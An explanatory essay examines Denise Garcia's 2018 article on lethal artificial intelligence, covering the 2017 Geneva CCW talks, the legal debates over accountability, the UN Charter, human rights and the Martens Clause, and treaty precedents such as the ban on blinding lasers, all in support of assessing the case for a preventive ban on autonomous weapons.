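# Denise Garcia's "Lethal Artificial Intelligence and Change" and the case for a preventive ban on autonomous weapons

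## The article, its author and the debate it entered in 2018

"Lethal Artificial Intelligence and Change: The Future of International Peace and Security" is an article by Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University. *International Studies Review* published it in June 2018 (volume 20, pages 334–341). Garcia argues that weapons able to kill without human control threaten the laws and norms that restrain war, and she concludes that states should prohibit these weapons in advance. Norms are standards of behaviour that states share, whether or not they are written into a treaty. Garcia uses "lethal artificial intelligence" to mean AI used to kill in war and in law enforcement.

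### The issue on change in world politics

The word "change" in the title comes from the theme of the journal issue. T.V. Paul of McGill University made "understanding change in world politics" the subject of the International Studies Association's annual convention when he was its president. Nearly 6,000 people and more than 1,500 panels and events were expected at the convention, held in Baltimore from 22 to 25 February 2017 (OUPblog, 2017). The journal issue followed sixteen months later, and Paul called it a "special presidential issue" in *New article on "Assessing Change in World Politics"*.

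The theme was broad. GSCIS (2016), the association's Global South caucus, invited papers for one of the presidential panels on the puzzle of why inequality had not changed since the Cold War, although power had spread among more states and non-state actors had risen. In the journal, He and Chan (2018) compared American and Chinese thinking on who brings change about, why it happens, and how, in *Thinking about Change*, the essay printed directly before Garcia's. Kacowicz and Miller (2018), in *The Problem of Peaceful Change Revisited*, asked how states can alter the status quo without war. Paul (2018) had a similar interest, and observed in a commentary on rising powers that other states have mostly accommodated newcomers during or after a war, as they did Germany and Japan after 1945.

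Garcia's title fits the journal issue if read as an answer to He and Chan's first question. A technology sets off the change, which could alter the system of rules that restrains the use of force. The remedy, new law, is also a change, and someone has to push for it. Six months earlier, in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), Garcia had named technology companies, scientists and civil society as the groups leading efforts to form new norms. In the same issue as Garcia's article, Kaldor's *Cycles in world politics* (2018) reached a similar view from a different starting point, arguing that social movements and new forms of communication are now the main agents of change, and that political institutions lag so far behind that the world needs new forms of global governance.

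### Garcia as scholar and campaigner

Garcia studied older weapons before she turned to autonomous ones. She took her doctorate in Geneva in 2006, and her Northeastern University faculty profile, *Denise Garcia*, lists two earlier books, one on emerging norms about small arms and the other on disarmament diplomacy. The subtitle of the second includes the words "moral progress in international relations", which suggests her outlook. She studies cases in which governments came to regard a weapon as unacceptable, and she thinks they can do it again.

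Garcia had applied this outlook to autonomous weapons well before 2018. In *Humanitarian Security Regimes* (2015), she examined agreements whose chief goals are to reduce suffering, prohibit harm and protect victims. She listed "killer robots" among the weapons that such efforts address, along with blinding lasers, landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear arms. A year later, in *Future arms, technologies, and international law* (2016), she described armed drones, autonomous weapons and the militarisation of cyberspace as three connected threats to civilians. In *Blog by Denise Garcia*, a summary of that article for the journal's readers, she warned that states were delaying preventive rules "at the peril of international security".

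She also took part in the campaign for a ban. She is vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists that has advocated the peaceful use of robotics since 2009. From 2017 to 2022 she sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, an expert group linked, according to her profile, to Germany's foreign ministry. She has testified to the United Nations on the subject, and one of her articles in *Foreign Affairs* has the subtitle "Why the United States Should Ban Them".

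Her position gave her a close view of the Geneva talks, but it also affects how her sources should be read. In the 2017 essay she takes her definition of an autonomous weapon from the robot arms control committee and welcomes the panel's first two reports as a new contribution to the discussion. These sources are best treated as the views of allies, so independent support for her claims would have to come from elsewhere.

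### Autonomous weapons, drones and the law

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) uses almost the same words, as did a 2012 Pentagon directive quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems".

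An autonomous weapon differs from a remotely piloted drone in who picks the target. A drone crew may sit thousands of kilometres away, and software may do much of the flying, but a person watches the camera feed and decides what to fire at. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision comes earlier, when a commander switches the system on, perhaps with limits on the area, time and type of target. Software then compares what the sensors detect with a description of a target, and the weapon fires if they match. The commander may not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when. The same aircraft could work either way, which is one reason inspectors would find it hard to tell the two apart from the outside.

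Definitions of autonomous weapons still differ in a way that matters for Garcia's case. The Pentagon's definition depends on whether an operator intervenes after activation. The robot arms control committee's definition, which Garcia adopts in the essay, depends on whether the weapon selects targets and applies force "without meaningful human control". Campaigners favour meaningful human control as the standard, meaning that a human must keep real control over each use of force. States have never agreed on what that requires in practice. A missile interceptor that fires by itself at incoming rockets, inside a small area that its crew has defined, is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but perhaps not under the committee's.

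The definition of an autonomous weapon affects whether a ban would still be preventive. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* held that only precursors and technology demonstrators existed, which made the weapons candidates for preventive arms control. Gill, in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, wrote in 2019 that no state admitted to having such a weapon in its inventory. Garcia was less sure how much time remained. Her essay lists three systems already in service or on the market whose degree of autonomy alarmed campaigners: Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, Norway's Joint Strike Missile, and Israel's Iron Dome. She writes that Iron Dome's software decides when to launch an interceptor without needing human intervention. If that description is right, Iron Dome meets the Pentagon's definition, and a ban using that definition would have come too late or needed an exception for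 defensive systems.

The law that such weapons would have to satisfy is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules carry most of the debate:

- **Distinction**: those who attack must direct their attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians.
- **Proportionality**: they must not attack where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
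- **Precaution**: they must do what is feasible to check the target and to spare civilians, and must call off an attack if the facts turn out to be different.

None of these rules mentions autonomy, but they require judgements about particular circumstances, and the dispute is over whether a person can make those judgements adequately when activating a weapon. States are also expected under humanitarian law to review the legality of new weapons before using them. Such law has usually followed events. *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* describes a "reactive approach" in which lawmakers adopt or amend rules after society has changed. Garcia wants states to adopt rules before the change happens.

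### Geneva, November 2017

States discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that 125 states had joined by the time Garcia wrote. It is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the main text and separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. One protocol prohibits blinding lasers, and another regulates landmines. A ban on autonomous weapons would be a new protocol, but the parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block it.

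After three rounds of informal talks, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body in which governments negotiate. It first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. A month later, Garcia published her account, *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in which she sorted the states into three groups.

China, Russia and the United States wanted to keep discussing how to define the weapons. They rejected both a treaty and a politically binding code of conduct, arguing that each state's own legal reviews of new weapons would suffice. Garcia objected that not every state carries out such reviews and that those that do are not open about them. Some European Union members, led by France and Germany, favoured a politically binding agreement built around human control, which would commit governments publicly without creating law.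 The Non-Aligned Movement, a large association of mostly developing countries, called for a prohibition treaty and for moratoria on production and use. Brazil pressed this view especially hard. Its ambassador, Guilherme Patriota, complained of a fourth year of unstructured discussion, and Brazil explored moving the talks to another forum.

Garcia counted more than 100 states that wanted a legally binding instrument of some kind, including 22 that supported a preventive prohibition on use. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda had joined the 22 that week.

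The figure of 22 countries is the better measure of the strength of the movement behind Garcia's proposal in 2018. It counts countries that had each declared a position, and the encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence arms race* gives the same figure for 2017, though this is weak corroboration. Garcia writes at one point that about 100 parties subscribe to the Non-Aligned Movement's call for a prohibition treaty and moratoria, but later that more than 100 want binding rules and only 22 of those want a prohibition. The two figures cannot both describe support for a ban. Most likely, she counted a statement made for the whole bloc as the view of each member. A government that lets a bloc statement pass has committed itself to much less than one that asks for a ban in its own name.

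China also fits poorly in her first group. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, China wanted to "negotiate and conclude" a new protocol that would ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but leave states free to develop them. This fell far short of what the campaigners wanted, but it also differed from the position of the United States and Russia, which refused any treaty.

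Garcia also lists thirteen countries that were reportedly building more autonomy into existing weapons, which helps to explain how states lined up: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Sweden, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea. The list includes every state she names in the first two groups, but not Brazil, Iraq or Uganda. On the whole, the governments most willing to renounce the weapons were those least likely to have them soon.

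The meeting produced no political declaration and no path to a treaty. The delegates agreed only to talk again in 2018, and even that depended on the convention's dwindling finances. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told them that "the CCW is failing", and Garcia traced the failure to the consensus rule and a lack of political will. Five years later, Human Rights Watch (2022) was still calling for a treaty process that would decide by majority vote. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose opinion carries unusual weight on the law of war, wanted states to keep human control over the critical functions of weapons. Unlike the campaigners, it did not ask for a new treaty at this stage.

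Observers outside the campaign were no more hopeful about the diplomacy. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, judged a strong ban unlikely in the near term because key states opposed it, though it allowed for norms that might support stronger rules later. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, published in May 2018, noted how little systematic academic work there was on AI and national security. It approached the subject through military innovation and the balance of power, whereas Garcia started from law and norms. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer later placed Garcia's 2016 article with the optimists, who saw potential for preventive rules. Others expected law always to lag behind and preferred to watch the norms that emerge from how militaries use autonomy.

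### From threat to remedy

Garcia had published the steps of her argument before June 2018, in the 2016 article and the 2017 essay. She argued that engineers have already automated much of how weapons position themselves, navigate and aim, that the underlying tools are widely available, and that an arms race is close. Such a race would weaken the norms that limit the use of force and protect civilians, and it would make war more likely. The existing safeguard, each state's review of its own weapons, is too patchy and secret to prevent this. States should therefore write the missing rules before the harm occurs, an approach Garcia named "preventive security governance" in 2016. The central rule should be a prohibition on weapons that escape meaningful human control.

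The last step is political. Garcia argued in the essay that the Red Cross should endorse a ban, that the negotiations should move to a forum that votes by majority, and that one permanent member of the UN Security Council should lead a group of like-minded states from Europe and Latin America towards a treaty. She suggested France for this role.

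## Legal reasoning and expert opinion: how lethal AI could weaken restraints on war

Garcia's case for early action depends on a prediction that autonomous weapons would loosen the restraints on war even if they worked as their designers intended. Her 2016 article and 2017 essay support it with five claims:

1. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers will use force more readily.
2. If no human takes the final decision to fire, responsibility for a wrongful killing becomes hard to assign.
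3. States will also use the weapons outside armed conflict, where human rights law protects life much more strictly.
4. Repeated use will wear down the norms on force and on protecting civilians, as Garcia thinks armed drones already have.
5. Rivals will race to match one another, which will spread the weapons and speed up the damage.

These claims rest on a mix of legal reasoning, analogy with drones and expert judgement, and some are much stronger than others.

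### Fewer soldiers at risk

In 2016 Garcia argued that drones, autonomous weapons and cyber attacks all allow warlike acts "without the traditional costs associated with them". Casualties turn voters against a war, so leaders who expect few casualties face less resistance. Gill, who chaired the Geneva talks, saw why a war that risked only "mangled metal and fried computers" would appeal to politicians. The prospect of spending less on veterans may also weaken restraint. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) cites an estimate that the US Department of Veterans Affairs spent $213 billion on medical and disability payments between 2001 and 2016, with another $1 trillion to follow by 2053.

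Garcia described scholars as "unanimous" in expecting a lower threshold for war. This overstated the agreement. Deptula (2023), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, expects the opposite. He commanded the force policing the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999. He argues that uncrewed aircraft are cheap enough to build in large numbers, so they could make up for three decades of decline in the American combat fleet and deter a major war. If war came anyway, he argues, faster targeting would help end it sooner.

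Autonomous weapons could both deter attacks and lower the threshold for using force, because the two effects concern different opponents. Deterrence works on a strong rival that is weighing a large attack. A lower threshold matters most for small strikes against people who cannot hit back, where Garcia's claim is plausible. But a remotely piloted drone already keeps its crew out of danger, so autonomy adds less than she suggests. It allows larger operations, since nobody has to steer each aircraft, and lets the aircraft keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link. A ban on the weapons would also leave open another way AI could lead to war, which is its use in the decision to fight. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a special issue on that use.

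### Responsibility for a wrongful killing

Garcia warned in 2016 of a "responsibility vacuum" and asked who would answer for an unlawful killing: the manufacturer, the programmers, the commander, or the subordinates who launched the weapon. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, Anderson and Waxman (2017), two law professors who oppose a ban, describe the difficulty: a soldier in the field cannot really understand the software, programmers work under civil standards of product liability, and planners cannot know exactly how the machine will behave in combat. Bode and Huelss add that large teams write these programs, that no member knows the whole program, and that parts of the code may interact in untested ways.

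Anderson and Waxman reply that criminal trials are only one way to enforce the laws of war. In their view, the laws are most effective when they bind a whole side, through its planning and rules of engagement and through the sanctions that others impose for breaches. They argue that it would be a mistake to give up machines that reduce deaths just so that there is always a person to punish.

This answers only part of Garcia's worry, which covers both criminal guilt and state responsibility. Criminal guilt usually requires intent or recklessness, which may be missing when a machine errs. State responsibility is easier to establish, because a state is responsible for any act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, and states answer for what their armed forces do. Anderson and Waxman are right that the law can hold states responsible.

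The second problem is finding out who sent the machine. An aircraft with no crew and no radio link leaves no pilot to capture and little signal to trace, so a government that denies launching it may escape the sanctions that Anderson and Waxman rely on. Garcia develops this point mainly for cyber attacks, but it also applies to robots, and Anderson and Waxman's reply does not answer it.

### Obeying one body of law and breaking another

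Garcia argued in 2016 that even if autonomous weapons could one day obey international humanitarian law, "they will disrespect other rules of international law".

Garcia's claim depends on how different bodies of law apply to different situations. Humanitarian law applies only once an armed conflict exists. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force at all. Article 2(4) prohibits force, Article 51 preserves self-defence against an armed attack, and the Security Council can authorise force. Human rights law applies in peace as well as war, and outside armed conflict it rarely permits killing. Garcia expects states to use most future weapons in peacetime, above all in law enforcement, so she does not regard their use outside armed conflict as a marginal case.

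Anderson and Waxman hold that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, as it does any new weapon. They argue that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it is indiscriminate by nature, is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, or has effects that nobody can control, as with a released virus, and that autonomy alone meets none of these conditions. Whether a particular use is legal depends on the setting. Aircraft fighting over the open ocean will meet few civilians, but the rules on distinction and proportionality would be very hard for a machine to follow in a crowded city. Commanders can also set limits stricter than the law, such as holding fire whenever the sensors detect any civilian. Anderson and Waxman consider it unjustified to assume that machines will never manage the harder judgements, and the progress of AI since 2017 has made that assumption harder to defend.

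But their analysis deals almost entirely with humanitarian law. They mention human rights law only in parentheses, as something that might apply in specific contexts. They therefore have a good answer to campaigners who say the weapons could never obey the laws of war, but not to Garcia's claim about the rest of international law.

Garcia wavers over whether new law is necessary. Early in the 2016 article she allows that existing law "may suffice", but near the end she writes that it is "not enough". Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) takes the firmer view that humanitarian law does not adequately address the legal, ethical, accountability and security concerns. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) now takes a middle position, calling for binding rules but seeking to prevent the use of only the most unacceptable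 autonomous weapons.

### A strike on a suspect in a country at peace

Suppose a state sends an autonomous aircraft over a country that it is not at war with and that has not consented to the flight. Officers have loaded a description of a man they suspect of planning attacks. Hours later the software finds a match and fires, killing the man and nobody else.

Under the Charter, the strike is a use of force on another state's territory, and the Security Council has not authorised it. Garcia reads self-defence narrowly. In her view, a state may repel an actual attack, but it may not punish a past one or strike first at a threat it anticipates. On that reading, the strike is unlawful however accurate the aircraft is. The United States takes a wider view and has used drones where it judged the host government "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat.

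Human rights law raises a separate objection. If there is no armed conflict, the man is not a combatant whom soldiers may kill on sight. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects his right to life, and Article 4 forbids states from suspending that protection even in an emergency. Police may generally kill only to stop an imminent threat to life when nothing less will do, so they must judge the threat at the moment of firing. The officers made that judgement hours earlier, when they could not know whether the man would be armed, asleep or trying to surrender.

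Under the law of state responsibility, the killing is the state's act if the aircraft belonged to its forces. The other country can demand reparation, but it must first show whose aircraft it was.

The strike might look faultless under humanitarian law alone, since the weapon hit the intended man and harmed no bystander. The attacking government would probably argue that humanitarian law governs the strike, because it is fighting an armed conflict with the man's organisation wherever its members go. If that argument succeeded, much of the human rights objection would no longer apply, but the Charter objection would remain.

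The example supports Garcia's claim that a weapon can satisfy one body of law and breach others. But a drone crew that killed the same man would also have broken the Charter and, in most cases, violated his right to life. Garcia partly concedes this. She discusses a complaint by Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, that the drone debate confuses tactics with technology, and she agrees that people seem to object mainly to the tactics. She argues that autonomous weapons would end the confusion because the robot would decide the tactics as well. This does not follow, because in the example people chose the country, the suspect and the policy of killing him. Autonomy removed the human judgement about whether the killing was necessary at that moment, and it may have made it easier to hide who was responsible.

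### The Martens Clause

The reasoning so far shows that autonomous weapons can breach other law, but Garcia wrote that they will. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles at sea, for example, need not violate the UN Charter or anyone's right to life. To condemn all autonomous weapons, Garcia needs a rule against giving a machine the decision to use force, whatever the result. The closest thing to such a rule in existing law is the Martens Clause.

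The clause says that where no treaty applies, people remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Versions of it now appear in the Geneva Conventions and in the preamble to the CCW.

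Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. Human Rights Watch described three readings in 2018. On the narrowest, the clause only restates that custom still binds states where no treaty rule applies. On the broadest, it is itself a source of law, so a weapon that offends humanity or public conscience is unlawful for that reason alone. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle view, using the clause as a guide to interpreting unclear rules. Garcia's argument requires something close to the broadest reading. She cites the International Court of Justice, which affirmed the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but the dispute has continued. She also describes the ban on unnecessary suffering as part of the clause, when it is a separate rule.

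Anderson and Waxman judge humanity by effects, so they consider it more humane to use a machine if it kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. Human Rights Watch counters that humane treatment requires compassion and an understanding of what a death means, and that a machine without them reduces its target to an object. Anderson and Waxman accept this as a genuine moral concern but think it is outweighed if machines save lives. Better data on accuracy would not resolve this disagreement.

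Public conscience is easier to measure. Human Rights Watch cites several surveys in which majorities opposed the weapons, and the 26 governments that supported a ban by July 2018. But Bode and Huelss cite the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who found that public opinion varies and may depend on whether the weapons would protect one's own troops or counter a foreign power's weapons. A prohibition that rests on public conscience could therefore weaken when a country feels threatened.

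### Drones and the formation of norms

Armed drones are Garcia's main evidence that using a weapon erodes norms. In *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, she writes that drones have enabled significant violations of the norm against the use of force. Her 2016 article quotes Philip Alston, a former UN investigator of extrajudicial killings, calling targeted killing across borders a "fundamental regression" in the law. In Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides*, the Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen also examines two decades of American drone strikes for clues about AI warfare.

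Many rules survive being broken, though, so violations alone do not prove that a norm is eroding. It erodes only when other states stop objecting or start to copy the violator. Bode and Huelss explain how this could happen. They distinguish fundamental norms, about what is right, from procedural norms, about what works within an organisation. Armed forces develop procedural norms as they design, test and use weapons, mostly out of public view, and what works can come to seem right. They cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets considered a threat to the country.

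Bode and Huelss argue that drone strikes created a status quo that is harder to challenge. They do not claim that the strikes created customary law, which requires widespread practice and a belief that the law requires or allows it. Their evidence comes mainly from one country's programme, and they propose a line of research more than they test a hypothesis. This evidence makes the erosion claim plausible but does not prove it.

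Drones may also have affected the rule on when to use force differently from the rules on how to use it, though Garcia treats them as decaying together. According to Anderson and Waxman, NATO asked for American drones in Libya in 2011 because its crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and unable to stay overhead long enough, to hit mobile vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians. Such precision can protect civilians in each strike while making strikes more tempting, so the rule on when to use force could weaken even as compliance with the rules on how to use it improved.

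Deptula expects autonomous weapons to extend these gains because they would have better sensors, misidentify fewer targets and be free from fatigue and rage. His strongest example is his own decision to drop inert bombs on Iraqi air defences near protected sites, which shows what precision can do when a person chooses the target. Many of his other examples, such as the Javelin anti-tank missile, also home in on a target that a person has picked. He also argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because by definition they select their targets, but a weapon that selects its targets can still select them badly.

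Bode and Huelss support Garcia's fear but cast doubt on her remedy. They conclude that practice will shape ideas about what force is appropriate whether or not states adopt a ban. Even if a treaty required meaningful human control, for example, armies would still settle through daily routine how many seconds an operator gets to veto an attack. But they also warn that established practice may make new binding rules harder to agree on, which is a reason to negotiate early. Their argument suggests that a useful treaty would have to cover development, testing and training as well as use.

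Anderson and Waxman want norms to form through practice. They want the United States and its allies to compare technologies and legal views informally for an extended period before anyone drafts a treaty. Negotiating too early, they argue, makes governments adopt rigid positions and encourages vague phrases such as "meaningful human control", which each side would interpret to suit itself. This is a fair criticism of the phrase. But if governments waited, the states that build the weapons would decide what counts as normal before the others had a say.

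### The race between rivals

Deptula concedes that autonomous weapons could lead to the arms race Garcia feared, or make crises less stable, but he doubts that treaties would help. He argues that the United States cannot opt out because Russia and China are advancing in this field and neither is inclined to respect humanitarian law. He prefers deterrence, backed by confidence-building measures such as careful testing and a public commitment to an ethical framework.

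This reasoning is evidence for Garcia's claim about rivalry. A former commander argues that his country must build the weapons because others are building them, and planners in Moscow and Beijing can say the same. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) criticises a similar argument from a 2024 AI exposition in Washington, where panellists suggested that responsible powers must acquire AI weapons to deter irresponsible ones.

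Deptula's argument about enforcement is stronger. He describes the alternative as "unilateral self-enforcement", which misstates a ban that would bind every party, but such a ban would need some way to detect violations. Bode and Huelss note that many existing weapons arguably need only a software update to become more autonomous. Garcia's argument about the danger of an arms race does not solve that problem. Her concern has since widened, and in *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) names the integration of AI into nuclear command as the most serious long-term risk.

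### The scientists' letters

Garcia relied on two open letters to show that people who understood the technology shared her fears. AI and robotics researchers published the first in July 2015 through the Future of Life Institute. They wrote that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", warned against starting an arms race, and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. By December 2017, according to Garcia, 3,721 researchers in the field and 20,467 other people had signed it. The second came in 2017 from Elon Musk and 115 others, mostly founders and heads of robotics and AI companies. They urged the states meeting in Geneva to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and avoid destabilising effects.

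The researchers asked for a narrower ban than Garcia did. Theirs covered only offensive weapons, so it would have allowed missile defences such as Iron Dome. The campaign groups she cites alongside them also wanted to prohibit defensive systems, and the rule she proposes in the essay makes no exception for such systems.

The signatories were authorities on what engineers could soon build and how easily others could copy it, which supports Garcia's sense of urgency. But skill in robotics gave them no special insight into whether leaders would start more wars or whether existing law is inadequate. The signatures are also weak evidence of opinion across the field, since people who disagreed had no reason to sign. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Anderson and Waxman cite, regarded the idea that machines could comply with the laws of war as a hypothesis to test by trying to build such machines.

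Human Rights Watch instead cites such letters as evidence of the public conscience to which the Martens Clause refers. The letters suit this purpose better, because the signatories were expressing a moral conviction as well as making a forecast. The legal weight of that conviction depends on which reading of the clause is correct.

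## Treaty precedents: the case for prohibiting a weapon in advance

Even if many scientists fear a new weapon, states are not bound to forgo it until they agree on a rule. Garcia calls agreeing on such a rule early "preventive security governance". Garcia defines it in the 2016 article as the codification of global norms that arise from existing international law and clarify how states expect one another to behave. It is meant for areas where rules are missing or imprecise.

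The definition does not require a prohibition. Garcia suggested that states extend the UN Charter's ban on force to cyberspace, and she wanted common norms of behaviour for drones. Autonomous weapons were the only one of the three that she wanted a treaty to prohibit outright. The norms also need not begin as treaties. Garcia gives the examples of diplomacy and piracy, where states followed customary rules long before they wrote them down.

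Garcia gives scientists and campaigners a large role in securing a preventive ban. She admits that treaty campaigns usually depend on evidence of harm, and a weapon that nobody has used has no victims. Her case has to rely on expert forecasts instead, so the scientists' letters matter more to it than they would to a campaign against landmines.

In the 2017 essay, Garcia used the simpler phrase "preventive prohibition". In February 2018, four months before her article appeared in *International Studies Review*, Cambridge University Press reposted a summary of the 2016 article in which Garcia gives the original definition. Her later book, *The AI Military Race*, has a broader subtitle, *Common Good Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, but according to Global Policy's *Book Review* it still includes expert communities and advocacy networks.

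### Precaution, from pollution to weapons

Garcia notes that environmental scholars have developed the idea of prevention further than security scholars. Their best-known version is the precautionary principle, under which serious possible harm can justify action before the evidence is complete. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions also shift the burden of proof, so a company that wants to sell a chemical must show that the chemical is safe.

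The principle works differently for weapons because armies buy them to do harm, whereas pollution is an unwanted by-product. To justify a ban, opponents of an autonomous weapon must therefore show that it would kill the wrong people or make war more likely, not just that it could kill people.

The risk of caution also depends on what rivals do. A country that gives up a weapon on its own may lose a war, a far worse outcome than the partial crop loss it risks by banning a pesticide. A defence ministry can therefore use the precautionary principle to argue for the weapon, treating defeat as the serious possible harm and arming before the evidence is complete. The R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank that opposes precautionary regulation of AI, reasons this way. It calls bans futile because many countries would never give up capabilities that their adversaries are developing, and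 it wants the United States to match those capabilities.

Garcia responds by shifting what she calls the "burden of military utility", so that governments would have to show why they need the weapon. This helps in a debate between governments and their critics, but does little for a government that cannot see what its rival is building.

The argument from irreversibility carries over much better from environmental law to autonomous weapons. Software is easy to copy, and armed forces that have planned and trained around a weapon argue for keeping it. These are good reasons for states to act early, if they are going to act at all.

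### What a list of treaties can show

Garcia concedes that "history works against preventive norm making". In the 2016 article she names only two weapons that states banned pre-emptively: expanding bullets in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1998. States adopted the laser protocol in 1995, and it entered into force in 1998. Expanding bullets are a doubtful example, because British troops had already fired them in colonial campaigns.

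She could also have listed treaties that keep weapons out of particular places. In 1959 states agreed not to militarise Antarctica, in 1967 not to put weapons of mass destruction in space, and in 1971 not to place them on the deep seabed. These bans have held, but according to Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, such bans succeeded only where the line was clear and weapons placed there would have had little military value.

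A list of successful treaties can show that early prohibition is possible and supply wording for a new treaty, but it cannot show how often prohibition works because it leaves out the failures. Scharre and Lamberth include failures in their table of 44 attempts at restraint, which range from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They judge that six failed outright, three were short-lived, and three more collapsed after the Cold War, while the results of another three are unknown. Even this table probably overstates how successful arms control has been, since it omits the many weapons that no one tried to restrict.

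The Hague conference of 1899 offers a fairer test, though a very small one, because no later author picked its three bans for their success. The delegates banned three new technologies, which were expanding bullets, gas delivered by projectiles, and explosives dropped from balloons. Only the ban on expanding bullets kept its weapon off the battlefield.

### Blinding lasers, expanding bullets and balloons

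The laser protocol is the best precedent for Garcia's proposal. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, but it does not forbid states to develop or own them. Armies gave up little, because they can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth find it hard to say why blinding a soldier should be worse than killing one, yet the ban has lasted. They credit its narrow scope and its focus on the weapon's purpose, which makes technical change less likely to undermine it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the protocol as a precedent for prohibiting AI more capable than humans.

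Armies had more to lose by giving up expanding bullets. These bullets flatten inside the body, so they are better at stopping a person and less likely to pass through and hit someone else, which is why police forces and hunters prefer them. Most armies have nevertheless avoided them, partly because of an earlier agreement, made in 1868, against exploding bullets. The United States never joined the 1899 declaration, but it has used expanding bullets only in a few hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations.

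Garcia fears the use of lethal AI in policing as well as in war. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets left police free to use them, and a treaty on autonomous weapons modelled on it could leave police free to use those weapons too.

The delegates banned bombing from balloons for five years because they were unsure what balloons would do in war and feared attacks on undefended cities, not because they thought a bomb from the air caused worse wounds than a shell. The ban expired, and a second conference renewed it in 1907, when aeroplanes were already flying. A month after the First World War began, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany later carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain.

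| | Blinding lasers (ban held) | Expanding bullets (ban mostly held) | Explosives from balloons (ban lapsed, then failed) | Autonomous weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military value | Low, because temporary dazzling does much the same job | Moderate | Unknown in 1899; governments later expected it to be high | High, especially where the enemy jams radio links |
| Ease of definition | Easy, by the purpose of the design | Easy, by how the bullet behaves in the body | Easy for balloons, harder for lawful targets | Disputed |
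| Verification | No inspections | No inspections, but an enemy can examine the ammunition | Raids are plain to see | Hard, because the software decides |
| Civilian use | Lasers are common | Police and hunters use the same bullets | Civilian aviation grew alongside | AI is everywhere |

Autonomous weapons resemble balloons more than lasers, mainly because of their military value. Everyone could see the raids, so problems with verification cannot explain why the balloon ban failed. The raids achieved little militarily, but governments bombed cities because they expected bombing to work, and they kept believing this for decades.

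Expectations had the same effect on the use of poison gas. In 1915 both sides hoped that gas would break the stalemate in the trenches, and they used it despite the 1899 ban. In the Second World War the main powers held large stocks but hardly used them on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth think this was because commanders now knew that gas would bring retaliation without changing the outcome. This complicates Garcia's case for a preventive ban. A weapon of unknown value may be easy to renounce in peacetime, because no army depends on it yet, but a desperate government is tempted to try it in war because its value is unknown.

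### A ban on delegating the decision to kill

Earlier treaties mostly prohibited categories of weapon. Garcia wrote in 2016 that a ban on autonomous weapons should instead prohibit "the delegation of authority to kill to machines". *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* uses more exact wording, which covers any weapon system that eliminates meaningful human control over "the critical functions and the decisions to kill". An aircraft that was lawful while a person chose its targets would become unlawful if software chose them instead.

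The history of gas weapons supports this approach. The 1899 declaration covered only gas fired in projectiles, so Germany could open 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand at Ypres in 1915 and maintain that it had broken no rule. A treaty that listed today's drones and missiles would soon have similar gaps. Scharre and Lamberth likewise advise that drafters of pre-emptive bans focus on a weapon's purpose, because drafters are unlikely to predict its technical details.

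But a rule about delegation would be hard for inspectors to check, and it stops being simple once lawyers ask how much control counts as "meaningful control." *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) attributes the halting progress of the talks particularly to disputes over that term and over how to define the weapons.

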